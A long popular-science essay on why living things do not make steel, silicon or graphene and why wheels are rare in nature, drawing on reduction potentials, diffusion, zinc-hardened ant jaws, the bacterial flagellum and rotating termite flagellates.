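Even at twenty times the energy, the total would be small. Suppose a cat's eighteen claws were steel and weighed a third of a gram each. The 6 grams of iron would take at least 40 kilojoules to produce, and a cat eats roughly 1,000 kilojoules a day. Even if the process wasted three-quarters of the energy, the whole set would take less than a fifth of one day's food. The cat wouldn't need to use ATP either. It could use sugar to pull the oxygen away from the iron, and 0.4 grams of sugar contains nearly enough energy to free a gram of iron.

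Taylor also concludes that energy is no obstacle and that there seems to be no fundamental reason why an animal could not evolve a metal skeleton. But he compares the activation energies for oxidising and reducing iron, 30 to 60 kilojoules per mole, with the 57 he gives for ATP, and these are different kinds of quantity. An activation energy is the height of the barrier that molecules must cross before they react. It affects how fast a reaction goes, and an enzyme can lower it. The ATP figure is the net energy a reaction releases, which determines what other reactions it can drive. Even with a low barrier, a reaction that takes in energy overall needs a source of that energy. The figure to compare with ATP's is therefore the net energy needed to reduce iron, 371 kilojoules per mole. Cells often use many ATPs to make a single product, so Taylor's conclusion about energy still holds.

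### Getting enough iron

Supply is a more serious problem. A cat gets perhaps 5 to 10 milligrams of iron a day from its food, so 6 grams is all the iron in one and a half to three years of meals. A steel skeleton would need far more. An adult human body contains about 4 grams of iron and absorbs 1 or 2 milligrams a day. At 2 milligrams a day, collecting a kilogram would take nearly 1,400 years.

Iron makes up about 5 per cent of the Earth's crust, but it hardly dissolves in water that contains oxygen. *The Grayness of the Origin of Life* describes how the ocean's supply of metals changed over Earth's history. The oldest metal-binding parts of enzymes suit iron and manganese, which dissolve well where there is no oxygen. Once oxygen had built up, iron became harder to get and copper and zinc became easier, but organisms continued to depend on iron. *Metals Are Integral to Life as We Know It*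 mentions the great effort modern organisms make to acquire it.

Scarcity does not rule out small metal parts, though. Chitons collect enough iron to fill their teeth with magnetite, an iron oxide that is 72 per cent iron by weight, and they keep replacing the teeth. A shortage of iron therefore cannot fully explain why the teeth contain an oxide instead of metal.

### Iron in water

Dissolved iron becomes metal only if something gives it electrons. Chemists compare substances by their reduction potential, measured in volts. Electrons move readily from a substance with a lower potential to one with a higher potential, and moving them the other way takes energy.

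| Change | Potential (volts) |
|---|---|
| Dissolved iron to iron metal | −0.44 |
| Hydrogen ions to hydrogen gas, at pH 7 | −0.41 |
| NAD⁺ to NADH, a common electron carrier in cells | −0.32 |
| Dissolved copper to copper metal | +0.34 |
| Dissolved silver to silver metal | +0.80 |
| Oxygen to water, at pH 7 | +0.82 |
| Dissolved gold to gold metal | +1.50 |

Iron's reduction potential is just below hydrogen's. Metallic iron in neutral water therefore tends to give its electrons to hydrogen ions and dissolve, and electrons that could make iron would more easily make hydrogen gas. The gap is small only because the value for iron assumes an extremely concentrated solution. At one millionth of that concentration, which is more realistic for a living body, iron's potential falls to −0.62 volts. Oxygen's potential is more than a volt above iron's, so oxygen has an even stronger tendency to take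 iron's electrons.

*From the Cosmos to the Cell*, a review of iron's role in life, puts the working range of iron in biology at about −0.5 to +0.4 volts. Proteins in that range switch iron between charges of +2 and +3 and never reduce it to zero, the charge it has as a metal. Haemoglobin, which Taylor offers as evidence that bodies already oxidise and reduce iron, never reduces it to metal either. A few bacteria use ATP to push electrons down to around −0.6 volts when they break benzene rings. Making iron metal is therefore at the very edge of what cells can do, and an enzyme that made it would have to keep out oxygen and avoid wasting electrons on making hydrogen.

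Forming solid metal doesn't require furnace heat or dry conditions. Electroplaters can coat objects with iron from a water-based solution at close to room temperature, but they use an outside electrical supply and solutions with much more acid and iron than any tissue could tolerate.

Some organisms get energy from electrons they take from iron. Murr (2006), in *Biological Issues in Materials Science and Engineering*, describes mine bacteria that speed up the oxidation of dissolved iron nearly a millionfold. Other microbes corrode steel tanks and pipes. Any animal with exposed iron would be a source of energy for such microbes.

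Corrosion alone does not explain why no organism builds with metal. Stainless steel and titanium implants last for decades in the human body because a thin, tight layer of oxide protects the metal underneath. Making these metals is harder for an organism than keeping them, particularly because titanium and the chromium in stainless steel bind oxygen much more tightly than iron does.

### Particles of gold, and possibly iron

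Electrons from NADH can reduce copper, silver and gold ions to metal. *On the origin of metal species in the human brain* (Brooks, Everett and colleagues, 2025) cites a bacterium that produces rounded gold particles 10 to 20 nanometres across at neutral pH, and mostly flat triangles of 50 to 400 nanometres in acid. Alfalfa plants accumulate gold particles in their shoots too. But Murr also reports that dead oat tissue forms gold particles from solution, so the process need not involve machinery that evolved for it.

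Even if an organism could join such particles into a solid part, gold is far too rare to build with. Copper is more plausible, but it is roughly a thousand times scarcer than iron in the crust, and too much free copper poisons cells. Skeletons probably lack copper more because it is scarce and toxic than because organisms can't make the metal.

Human brains may contain an exception to the rule that organisms have no metallic iron. *Label-Free In Situ Chemical Characterization of Amyloid Plaques in Human Brain Tissues* (2024) used X-rays to find magnetic, metallic iron in the protein deposits that mark Alzheimer's disease. The body may have made this iron, or it may have come from polluted air. Brooks and colleagues explain that inhaled particles up to about 200 nanometres across may travel along nerves from the nose into the brain, and that a particle's shape does not reliably show where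 it came from. The iron occurs as microscopic traces in diseased tissue, and the body builds nothing from it.

### Growing and reshaping metal

As a child's bones grow, cells hollow them out by dissolving mineral with acid. Acid would also dissolve iron, but each gram would release nearly half a litre of hydrogen. Surgeons have seen this problem with magnesium implants, which are meant to dissolve after the bone heals but sometimes leave pockets of gas.

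Adding metal in the right place would be difficult too. Bone cells control where mineral forms by controlling the fluid and protein around them. Metal conducts, so electrons supplied at one point can cause more metal to build up anywhere on the surface that the solution reaches. Electroplaters, for example, have trouble with thick deposits at edges and corners. Cells might prevent this by insulating the surface with protein and leaving gaps where metal should form, but the insulation would also have to evolve before the metal was useful.

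The evidence supports a building constraint on iron and steel, though it is less certain than a law of physics. To make these metals, cells would need electrons at the limit of their range, almost no oxygen, and far more dissolved iron than they normally tolerate. Because a body would have to meet all these conditions at once, a steel bone would very likely be unreachable even if some arrangement of cells could build it.

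### Metal atoms without metal

Many animals harden their tools with zinc or manganese instead. The metal atoms stay separate from one another, attached to protein, and can make up about a fifth of the material's dry weight. According to the University of Oregon's *Unique materials help insects with tiny muscles puncture tough skin*, every spider and ant has parts hardened this way.

Schofield and colleagues pressed a tiny diamond probe into fresh samples to measure their hardness. The plain part of a leafcutter ant's jaw measured 0.37 GPa and its zinc-rich teeth 0.99 GPa. The corresponding values for a spider's fang were 0.52 and 1.37 GPa. Aluminium tested the same way measured 0.72 GPa, and stainless steel 4.1 GPa. The ant's tooth is therefore harder than aluminium, but less than a quarter as stiff.

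The team then calculated how much the zinc helps an ant bite another ant. Both the tooth and the victim's armour deform slightly under pressure, which spreads the force over a wider area, but a stiffer tooth spreads it less. In their model, the force needed to pierce is proportional to 1/E², where E is the combined stiffness of the two surfaces. Zinc raises the tooth's stiffness from 5.3 to 9.2 GPa, and the armour's stiffness is 5.3 GPa, so the ant needs only 62 per cent as much force as it would without zinc. Against a soft leaf it would still need 98 per cent, because nearly all the deformation happens in the leaf.

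Wear makes a bigger difference. As a tip wears, it gets blunter and needs more force to pierce, which wears it faster. In the model, once the tip is worn, a scorpion with a zinc-hardened sting needs 22 per cent of the force that it would need with a plain one. The figure for a marine worm is 16 per cent. These are estimates from simple models, but the team had confirmed in earlier experiments that the force needed to pierce a thick target rises with the area of the tip.

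Calcium minerals can be just as hard, so the advantage of zinc seems to be sharpness. The mineral grains in a crab's claw are about 2 micrometres wide and 15 long, which is too large to form the cutting edge of an ant's jaw, with its radius of 50 nanometres. Schofield and colleagues found no clumps of zinc in ant teeth down to a scale of a few nanometres, and Kato, Kashiwabara and colleagues (2026), in *Zinc accumulation in the jaw of Nereis aibuhitensis*, found that the zinc in a worm's jaw is mostly non-crystalline as well. A tip one-tenth as wide needs about one-hundredth of the force to pierce a thick target, which matters a great deal to an animal with tiny muscles.

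The animal forms the tool from protein, lets it harden, and then adds the zinc, much as a virus assembles its shell before strengthening it. Leafcutter ants do not process leaves with their jaws until the zinc has arrived, according to a University of Oregon summary. Schofield and colleagues also propose that each evolutionary step could have helped, with small amounts of zinc linking proteins together and larger amounts filling the gaps between them. The egg-laying organs of some insects contain less than 1 per cent zinc or similar elements and might resemble an early stage, but nobody has yet tested whether such small amounts strengthen them.

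Researchers in Vienna call worm jaws "bio-metals". AIP Publishing's *What is a Bio-Metal?* (2026) reports that the jaws resist small dents more strongly than large ones, as copper and silver do. But the jaws' stiffness also varies with the size of the dent, unlike that of ordinary metals. The atoms in a metal also share loose electrons, which let it conduct electricity, while the metal atoms in a jaw are bound to protein.

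Other animals use iron that has already combined with oxygen or sulfur, so there is much less left for water and air to attack. The scaly-foot snail, which lives at deep-sea vents, has iron sulfide on its shell and foot. Schofield and colleagues tested the magnetite in one chiton's teeth by two methods, and it was harder than stainless steel by one and about half as hard by the other. Limpet teeth contain fibres of goethite, a mineral also found in rust, and tiny samples of the teeth have withstood 3 to 6.5 GPa in tension, more than Vogel's steel. So an animal that needs a small hard part can make it without metal. But these minerals lack metal's resistance to cracking, which matters more in a leg than in a tooth that will soon be replaced.

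### What heat does

The highest temperature at which anyone has grown an organism is 122 °C. Experimenters kept the organism, a microbe from a deep-sea vent, under pressure to stop the water boiling. Few animals can live for long above 50 °C. At higher temperatures the weak bonds that hold proteins in shape break, and in water much hotter than 122 °C, ATP soon breaks down too.

Furnace heat lets atoms move through solids. The Arrhenius formula gives the rate of this movement, or diffusion, as D = D₀e^(−Q/RT), where T is the temperature above absolute zero, R is a constant (8.314 joules per mole per degree), Q is the energy barrier an atom must cross to change places, and D₀ depends on the material. For iron atoms moving through the form of iron found at 1,100 °C, Q is about 284 kilojoules per mole and D₀ is 5 × 10⁻⁵ square metres per second.

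At 1,100 °C, or 1,373 degrees above absolute zero, Q/RT is 24.9 and D is 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ square metres per second. An atom typically wanders about a hundredth of a millimetre in a day. At 37 °C, Q/RT is 110 and D falls to 7 × 10⁻⁵³. The atom would need around 10²⁵ years to move by its own width, and the universe is only about 10¹⁰ years old. (Iron has a different crystal structure at 37 °C, and atoms move faster along flaws, but these effects are far too small to make up a difference of 37 orders of magnitude.) Small atoms move faster. Carbon, which fits between the iron atoms, can move about a micrometre a year through iron at body temperature.

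Smiths and potters rely on diffusion. A smith heats steel to spread carbon through it before quenching, and a potter fires clay so that its particles fuse. Diffusion would matter less to a cell because, as Taylor points out, bodies build from the bottom up, so they could put each atom where it belongs and it would not need to move afterwards. Electroplaters already make some alloys cold, including brass, by depositing two metals together. But a cell could not remove flaws from finished metal by heating it, or harden steel by heating and quenching.

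Heat also changes which reactions are possible. Carbon cannot take the oxygen from iron oxide at room temperature, however long they are left together, but it can at several hundred degrees. Silicon binds oxygen much more tightly than iron does. Manufacturers use carbon to strip the oxygen from quartz at around 2,000 °C, purify the silicon, and then grow crystals from a melt at 1,414 °C. In neutral water, making silicon from silica would take electrons at about −1.3 volts, a far more negative potential than any known in a cell. Pure silicon is therefore a better example than iron of a limit on what organisms can build.

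Living things are too cool to run an efficient heat engine. No heat engine can turn more than 1 − T_cold/T_hot of its heat into work, with temperatures in kelvin. One running between a 37 °C body and 20 °C air could convert at most 5.5 per cent. Even with its hot side at 122 °C, the record temperature for life, the limit would be 26 per cent, and a real engine would convert less. Muscle is about 25 per cent efficient. Vogel is right that some engines are more efficient than muscle, but they need much hotter parts. The bombardier beetle does spray liquid at about 100 °C, which it makes by mixing chemicals in a tough-walled chamber, but only in brief bursts.

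### Glass made cold

Glassmakers melt sand at around 1,500 °C, but sponges and single-celled algae called diatoms make glass at the temperature of the sea. They take up silicic acid, a dissolved form of silica in which each molecule has a silicon atom bonded to four OH groups. Two of these molecules can join through a shared oxygen atom and release a molecule of water. Repeating this reaction produces solid silica. In many sponges, an enzyme speeds up the reaction around a thread of protein. Diatoms make their silica inside a membrane pouch, where proteins and other molecules help it form quickly, and they can build a new half of their shell within hours. The particles in the finished shell are about 50 nanometres across.

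Biological glass usually contains some water and is less pure than the best manufactured glass. But the glass needles of some sponges carry light like optical fibres, and they resist cracking better than those fibres because thin layers of protein separate their layers of glass.

Organisms can make silica but not silicon because making silica doesn't require removing its oxygen. A glassmaker uses heat to soften a material so that it can flow into a new shape, but an organism can grow the shape by adding a little material at a time. A chipmaker needs the oxygen removed, and gradual growth can't replace the heat used to do that. Fired ceramics are an intermediate case. No tissue can bake clay until its particles fuse, but cells can produce dense, hard minerals, such as those in enamel and shell, without baking them.

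### Kevlar and graphene

Kevlar, the fibre in many bulletproof vests, seems like another material that life could never make. Its long, stiff molecules do not dissolve in water, so manufacturers dissolve them in concentrated sulfuric acid and spin the solution, which lines the molecules up. By Vogel's figures, the fibre is 1.8 times as strong as spider silk but absorbs only a fifth as much energy.

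*Why Is Flesh So Weak?* argues that skin could nevertheless have contained something like Kevlar. Industrial Kevlar alternates two ingredients that are uncommon in nature, but p-aminobenzoic acid, which is common, can link to itself to form a similar chain. One commenter replied that bacteria already make small molecules with such links, and that the ribosomes of *E. coli* will join aramids, the family of molecules that includes Kevlar, if given the right transfer RNAs. Another doubted that the single-ingredient chain would be as strong, since the bonds between neighbouring chains would line up differently. Still, in the 1960s, before Kevlar, the DuPont chemist Stephanie Kwolek spun a very strong, stiff fibre from this kind of chain.

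The remaining problem, the acid, may not be as serious as the post's author thinks. Cellulose does not dissolve in water either, yet plants make strong fibres from it by pushing many chains side by side through the cell membrane, so that they line up as they form. A cell could perhaps do the same with an aramid. It would need a supply of the ingredient, a way to link it and machinery to line up the chains, and having only one or two of these would bring little benefit. The commenter who described the ribosomes thought such a leap was unlikely to evolve. Kevlar skin therefore probably could not evolve. It might not be much use anyway because, as the post's author says, Kevlar does little against crushing or piercing, which is how teeth do damage.

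Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. A square metre of it could support a 4-kilogram cat and would weigh less than one of the cat's whiskers, but it is so thin that anyone could tear it by hand. It would need many layers to be as strong as skin. A commenter, encouraged by a new AI program that designs enzymes for reactions unknown in nature, suggested designing enzymes to build graphene ring by ring. The commenter then remembered that large, flat carbon molecules barely dissolve in water, which no enzyme can change. As with diamond, there is a chemical reason to doubt that cells could make graphene, whatever evolution had tried.

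A body built from strongly bonded carbon would be less tough than the strength of its bonds might lead one to expect. In the discussion of *Why Yudkowsky Is Wrong About Covalently Bonded Equivalents*, one reader looked up fracture toughness and found about 2 for ordinary diamond, 26.6 for specially engineered diamond, and 2 to 4 for bone. Bone's toughness rises to as much as 20 as a crack spreads and tiny side cracks deflect it. A physicist in the same discussion imagined a composite of diamond and graphene, layered like mother-of-pearl to stop cracks, and guessed that it would outperform bone, tooth and silk by less than a factor of ten.

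## Why do so few organisms have freely rotating parts?

A wheel can be made without metal or furnace heat. People made some of the earliest ones from wooden planks, and horn or shell would probably work for a small one. So animals must lack wheels for a different reason than they lack steel. Biologists have argued about that reason for decades, mostly in conversation and teaching. Michael LaBarbera of the University of Chicago began his 1983 paper, *Why the Wheels Won't Go*, by calling the question part of his profession's folklore. *Again, Why Don't Animals Have Wheels?* (Improbable Research, 2013) reprints the passage.

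A freely rotating part can turn without limit in one direction relative to the body that carries it. Ordinary joints can't do this. An owl can turn its head about 270 degrees, but then has to turn it back. Two insect joints that look like machinery also turn through only a fraction of a circle and then return. Young planthoppers of the genus *Issus* have curved rows of gear teeth at the tops of their hind legs, which mesh so that both legs kick at the same moment, and the hip of one kind of weevil is a screw that turns in a threaded socket. A pangolin that curls up and rolls downhill has no freely rotating part either, because its whole body turns together.

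Nearly every living cell contains proteins that rotate freely, so the question is why such parts are almost unknown at sizes we can see.

### The case that animals cannot build wheels

The biologist Richard Dawkins gave two reasons in a 1996 newspaper article, which Live Science's *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels?* quotes. The first is a building constraint, because a living part that kept turning would twist up its own blood vessels and nerves. At two turns a second, an artery would pick up 7,200 twists in an hour. The second is that evolution may be unable to reach a wheel by small steps, as it can reach an eye from a patch of light-sensitive cells, because half a wheel gives an animal no advantage.

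A rough slice of log on a loose peg will turn, though badly, so Live Science goes too far in adding that a wheel must work perfectly to work at all. But a part must rotate freely to work as a wheel. A joint that turns 300 degrees still has to stop and turn back, so an animal can use it only as it would use a leg.

The twisting argument also has a loophole. New Times Broward-Palm Beach's *The Straight Dope* describes a demonstration with a ribbon that joins a table to a compact disc. If the ribbon loops over the disc's edge to its far side, and the loop swings round once for every two turns of the disc, the disc can turn forever without twisting the ribbon. A blood vessel could in principle do the same. But the loop has to pass around the outside of the disc, so a wheel on the ground would run over its own artery, and an axle fixed to the body would block the artery's path. A looped blood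 vessel might therefore supply a rotor that hung free in a cavity, but not a wheel that carries weight.

Engineers get fluids and electricity into spinning machinery through seals and sliding contacts, so no law of physics prevents a rotating part from being supplied. The limit has to come from what cells can make. The newspaper column Science Musings (1993) argues that what engineers can do must be possible in principle for nature, but this doesn't follow, because engineers have metals and separately made parts.

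Muscles are another obstacle because they can only pull and must attach to both of the parts they move. A muscle that ran from body to wheel would twist as the wheel turned, like the artery. A cyclist avoids this by pushing on a crank. An animal could do the same, but it would need a crank as well as a wheel.

### LaBarbera's argument that wheels would be of little use

Thirteen years before Dawkins's article, LaBarbera argued that wheels are rare mainly because they would seldom help an animal, and secondarily because they are hard to build. The physiologist Jared Diamond discussed the paper in *Nature*, and *Toilets and Wheeled Elephants* (G:alpines, 1983), a post on the early internet forum Usenet, quoted much of Diamond's discussion.

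On a good surface, wheels use less energy than walking. By Diamond's figures, walking uses 0.75 calories per gram of body weight per kilometre, a wheelchair 0.57 and a bicycle 0.15. But natural ground is rarely hard, level and open. A wheel sinks into soft ground along its whole path, while a foot sinks in only where it lands. Rolling resistance on fairly firm soil is five to eight times what it is on concrete. That increase would cancel a bicycle's fivefold advantage over walking if cyclists had only rolling resistance to overcome, but some of their energy goes into overcoming air resistance, so the real loss is smaller. On sand, rolling resistance is ten to fifteen times the concrete figure, though walking is harder there too.

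Small wheels have more trouble with bumps. To pull a wheel of radius R over a step of height h, the horizontal force at the axle has to be √(2Rh − h²)/(R − h) times the weight on the wheel. A rat on skates with wheels 2 centimetres across would need a force 1.3 times the weight on the wheel to get over a 4-millimetre pebble. A bicycle wheel 68 centimetres across would need only 0.15 times the weight on it. Small bumps are also much more common than large ones, so a small animal would often meet bumps this large relative to its wheels. Trees and rocks also get in the way, and a wheeled animal cannot step sideways between them. Walker (1991), in *Ideas in theoretical biology Why legs and not wheels?*, argues that muscles that pull against each other let an animal change direction immediately in response to what it senses.

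People have also given up wheels when other transport suited them better. According to The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series, wheels nearly disappeared from the deserts of the former Roman Empire after the Romans left, because one boy could manage six camels while an ox cart needed a driver and several thirsty oxen. Those people knew how to build wheels, so they must have stopped using them because carts were less useful and took more resources to run.

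LaBarbera also claimed that organisms have evolved to use rotation wherever it is a practical way to travel. One example in Science Musings is *Nannosquilla decemspinosa*, a small crustacean on the Pacific coast of Panama. Its legs are too short for walking on land, so when waves strand it, it somersaults backwards over the sand, rolling like a hoop for nearly half of each somersault. Dung beetles roll balls, and tumbleweeds roll across open plains. These cases partly support LaBarbera, because rolling does tend to appear on hard, open ground. But they also count against him, because even where rolling is useful, no animal has wheels, and only whole bodies or outside objects roll.

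His argument also applies only to transport. Engineers use rotation in pumps, fans, drills and winches, which don't need roads. Hearts pump well by squeezing, but rough ground can't explain why they don't contain impellers.

### Propellers and fins

Rough ground doesn't explain why fish lack propellers. LaBarbera compared the efficiency of propellers and fins, meaning the share of the supplied power that becomes useful thrust. Science Musings reports his figures as about 60 per cent for a ship's propeller, 80 per cent for an aircraft's and up to 96 per cent for a flexible fin that swings from side to side. Diamond concluded that the puzzle was why engineers had not adopted fins.

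Later work supports a smaller advantage. *Advantages of Natural Propulsive Systems* puts the efficiency of typical ship propellers below 70 per cent, and that of fish and marine mammal tails between 70 and just over 90 per cent. Animals that paddle are less than 33 per cent efficient, so a duck would have much more to gain from a propeller than a tuna would.

Part of the remaining gap comes from size and load. A propeller wastes less energy if it pushes a lot of water back slowly than if it pushes a little water back fast. For an ideal propeller the maximum efficiency is 2/(1 + √(1 + C)), where C is the thrust divided by the product of the area swept, half the water's density and the speed squared. At C = 3 the limit is 67 per cent, and at C = 0.2 it is 95 per cent. A fish's tail sweeps a large area for the thrust it produces, so its C is low. The large, slow propeller of the *Gossamer Condor*,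 a human-powered aircraft, reached 88 per cent for the same reason.

Tests of artificial fins fit this explanation. Reporting on work at the Dutch research institute MARIN, Pohjalainen and Dang (2025) write that fins have exceeded 90 per cent efficiency, but only at very low thrust for their size. A new system, with several fins on a turning disc, should exceed 80 per cent at full scale. They write that ships seldom use fins mainly because of reliability rather than efficiency.

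The 96 per cent figure is a poor guide to what live fish achieve, because it is unclear what efficiency means for them. In *Efficiency of Fish Propulsion*, Maertens, Triantafyllou and Yue (2015) call the efficiency of a flexible, self-propelled body "ill-defined". They suggest comparing the power the fish uses with the power needed to tow its body, held straight and rigid, at the same speed. LaBarbera's conclusion still holds, because a fish with a good tail would gain little from a propeller and might do worse with one.

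### Rotating machines inside cells

For something as small as a bacterium, water is effectively very thick. A stiff paddle that swings back and forth can't move the cell forward, because each return stroke undoes the stroke before it. A turning corkscrew can, and so can a flexible tail that passes bending waves along its length, as a human sperm's does. Many single-celled organisms swim with short hairs that bend one way on the power stroke and another way on the return. Rotation is therefore useful at this scale, but it isn't the only way to swim.

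The most common rotating machine in living things is ATP synthase, which makes most of the ATP in animals and plants. It sits in a membrane and lets hydrogen ions through, and the ions turn a ring of proteins and a central shaft. The turning shaft changes the shape of a stationary head, causing it to make three molecules of ATP per turn. In human cells, the ring has eight parts and uses eight ions per turn. It can spin more than a hundred times a second.

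The machine also runs backwards, and in 1997 Japanese researchers used this to show that it turns. They fixed the head to glass, attached a long glowing filament to the shaft, supplied ATP and watched the filament rotate under a microscope. The torque, or turning force, was about 40 piconewton-nanometres. Splitting one ATP releases roughly 83 piconewton-nanometres of energy in a cell, and the machine uses three ATPs per turn. The measured torque is therefore close to the maximum possible, 3 × 83 ÷ 2π, which means the machine wastes very little of the energy.

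Rotary swimming motors have evolved at least twice, once in bacteria and once in archaea, single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria but belong to a separate branch of life. Archaea swim with a rotating filament that runs on ATP, and its proteins show that it evolved from a different structure than the bacterial flagellum did. Unlike the flagellum, it grows from the base, where new pieces are added beside the motor and push the older ones outwards, so it needs no hollow channel.

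### The bacterial flagellum

The bacterial flagellum is the best understood freely rotating part in nature. Its motor is 30 nanometres in diameter, in a cell 1,000 to 2,000 nanometres long (Namba, 2008, *Revealing the mystery of the bacterial flagellum*). In *E. coli* and *Salmonella*, rings in the inner membrane and just beneath it form the rotor. A rod runs outwards from the rotor through the cell wall and outer membrane, where two more rings act as a bushing. Outside the cell, a short, flexible hook connects the rod to the filament, a stiff corkscrew about 20 nanometres thick and often 10,000 nanometres long.

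The cell builds all this from the inside out:

1. Proteins in the inner membrane form the base ring, with an export gate at its centre, and the ring beneath it assembles.
2. The gate sends out the parts of the rod. The bushing rings form around the rod from proteins that reach them by another route.
3. The hook grows until it is about 55 nanometres long. A protein that works like a ruler then makes the gate switch from hook parts to filament parts.
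4. The gate also expels a protein that had been blocking the genes for the filament, so the cell makes filament protein in bulk only when there is a hook to attach it to.
5. The filament grows at its far end, and motor units gather around the rotor.

A filament 10,000 nanometres long contains about 20,000 copies of one protein, flagellin. The gate unfolds each copy and feeds it into a channel 2 nanometres wide that runs the length of the filament. At the tip, a cap of five proteins gives each copy room to fold into place. Without the cap, flagellin escapes into the water. Electron-microscope structures of the whole external flagellum, published in 2025, support a mechanism in which the cap rotates as each copy locks in, opening a space for the next.

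The far end of the filament therefore grows without living tissue and without a tube that crosses from a fixed part to a moving one. The channel begins at the centre of the rotor and turns with it. The filament needs only new protein, until it is long enough. It consumes no nutrients, although Science Musings says that nutrients drift across the gap between the bacterium and its flagellum.

Even this supply slows as the filament lengthens. Researchers measured the slowdown by dyeing successive stretches of growing filaments different colours. The filaments grew at about 100 nanometres a minute at first, which is three or four flagellin molecules a second. The measurements fit a model in which the gate pushes each chain into the channel and random motion carries it the rest of the way.

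The existence of the bacterial motor was long in doubt. According to Asimov Press' *Animalcules and Their Motors*, a German naturalist saw flagella in the 1830s, but nobody knew how they worked until the later twentieth century. In 1974 Michael Silverman and Melvin Simon showed that flagella rotate rather than wave. When they stuck the ends of flagella to glass, the bodies of the bacteria spun instead.

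In *E. coli*, up to about eleven motor units surround the rotor, each anchored to the cell wall. In 2020 two teams found that each unit has five copies of one protein in a ring around two copies of another. This arrangement suggests that each unit is itself a small rotary motor. As hydrogen ions pass through it, the outer five proteins turn around the inner two and push the rotor round like a small gear against a large one. The rotor has about 34 matching positions, so each ring of five would turn about 6.8 times (34 ÷ 5) for each turn of the flagellum. Manson, Nan and colleagues (2022), in *Biological Rotary Nanomotors*, include these units in a wider class of ion-driven motors with the same five-to-two arrangement.

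An *E. coli* flagellum can turn about 300 times a second, and some sodium-driven flagella turn about 1,700 times a second. When the *E. coli* flagellum turns 300 times a second, the small rings would be turning about 2,000 times a second. Under heavy load, the *E. coli* motor exerts roughly 1,300 piconewton-nanometres of torque, more than thirty times that of ATP synthase. It maintains most of this torque up to about 170 turns a second, above which the torque falls steeply.

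The motor can also reverse, although the small rings always turn the same way. A signalling protein binds to the rotor and changes the rotor's shape. Structures from 2024 support the idea that the small rings push on the outer side of the large ring before the change and on its inner side afterwards. This would reverse the large ring because a wheel turning clockwise drives a ring anticlockwise from outside but clockwise from inside.

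The cell replaces motor units while the flagellum runs. In 2006, researchers in Oxford attached a glowing protein to the units and used a laser to bleach those in one motor. New glowing units soon appeared, and each stayed for about half a minute on average before it drifted back into the membrane. More units join the motor under a heavier load. The units can join and leave because weak bonds hold them in place, as in other kinds of self-assembly.

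How the flagellum evolved is still under study. Dawkins once suggested that its motor came from a molecular syringe that some bacteria use to inject proteins into other cells. *More obsolete Dawkinsian evidence for evolution* argues that this has not held up, because flagella are far more widespread than the syringes and probably came first. If the syringe descends from the flagellum instead, a flagellum's export machinery can be useful without rotation. The five-to-two motors also do other jobs, such as helping to bring nutrients through a bacterium's outer membrane. A flagellum with half its parts missing may not swim, but some of its parts are useful by themselves, so the valley in Dawkins's argument need not be deep for a molecular wheel.

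### Axles and rotors designed by computer

Natural motors evolved over a very long time, so we can't tell from them how easily proteins form a wheel and axle. Alexis Courbet, David Baker and their colleagues tested this more directly in 2022 by using a computer to design proteins not found in nature. Some of these proteins join to form an axle, and others form a ring around it. The parts assembled correctly both in a test tube and inside bacteria that carried their genes.

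A ring can turn only if it grips its axle loosely. If both have three identical sides, they fit together best in three positions, 120 degrees apart, and the ring may settle in one of them. If the axle has five sides and the ring has three, there are fifteen equivalent positions, 24 degrees apart, and the barriers between them are usually smaller. The designers used such combinations to control how the parts would move. Electron microscopy then showed rings at a range of angles on their axles, in the pattern predicted from the designs.

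These images show frozen molecules, so they record the rings' positions but not their motion. Nothing drove the rings, so random jostling would turn them equally in both directions. Other laboratories have made DNA rotors that turn steadily in one direction when a voltage drives ions past them. Self-assembly can therefore put a ring on an axle, so construction does not prevent wheels at this scale. Making the ring do useful work is harder.

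### A cell that turns its own head

ATP synthase and the flagellum are molecules, so they don't need nutrients. But a single-celled organism from the gut of a Florida termite has a living part that rotates. Tamm and Tamm (1974), in *Direct Evidence for Fluid Membranes*, found that its front end, or head, rotates continually with the nucleus relative to the rest of the cell, at up to one turn every 1.5 seconds.

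Bacteria that live in pockets on the cell's surface made the motion easy to see. Those on the head rotated while those on the body stayed still, with a sharp boundary between them. Electron microscopy showed that the membrane was unbroken across this boundary. The two researchers concluded that the membrane is fluid enough to flow round as the head turns. When a head stuck to debris, the body turned the opposite way. In a few abnormal cells the membrane seemed to have stiffened, and these cells had nearly twisted themselves in half.

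A rod called the axostyle, which runs the length of the cell, drives the head. In *Laser microbeam study of a rotary motor in termite flagellates* (1978), Tamm cut the rod with a laser. The rear piece then turned about 1.5 times as fast, as a motor would when its load is removed, and a middle piece could rotate by itself. The rod must therefore generate torque along its length. In *ATP Reactivation of the Rotary Axostyle in Termite Flagellates*, Yamin and Tamm later killed cells with glycerol but left their rods intact, then made the rods turn again by adding ATP. How the rod generates torque is unknown.

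Related flagellates in Australian termites also turn their heads. *Rotary Movements and Fluid Membranes in Termite Flagellates* (Tamm and Tamm, 1976) found that one group probably has an internal motor like the Florida species, while another turns its head by beating its flagella against the surrounding fluid. The Florida species also carries bacteria with flagella, and *Flagellated ectosymbiotic bacteria propel a eucaryotic cell* (Tamm, 1982) showed that these bacteria push the cell along. Thousands of bacterial rotary motors therefore propel the cell, while another rotary motor turns the surface the bacteria are attached to.

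These cells are an exception to the claim that a living part cannot rotate and stay connected. The connection is liquid and flows, so no tube has to cross a gap. Nobody knows what the rotation is for, and Tamm and Tamm doubted anyone would ever find out. A larger animal could hardly rotate a part this way, because a cell membrane tears if its area stretches by more than a few per cent, and tissues that bear weight need solid links between their cells, which would stop the flow.

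### How far diffusion can supply a living wheel

A wheel with no continuous connection to the body would have to get its food and oxygen by diffusion, the random wandering of molecules. A molecule typically takes a time t = L²/2D to diffuse a distance L, where D measures how quickly it spreads. For a small molecule in water, D is about 10⁻⁹ square metres per second.

| Distance | Typical time |
|---|---|
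| 1 micrometre (a bacterium) | half a millisecond |
| 0.1 millimetres | 5 seconds |
| 1 millimetre | 8 minutes |
| 1 centimetre | 14 hours |
| 10 centimetres | 58 days |

Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so diffusing a centimetre takes a hundred million times as long as diffusing a micrometre. In most human tissues, cells are within about 0.1 to 0.2 millimetres of a blood vessel, and cells much further away die. According to Science Musings, Stephen Jay Gould argued that only creatures the size of bacteria can have rotating appendages because diffusion is too slow over longer distances. He added that a larger part has less surface through which to supply each unit of its volume.

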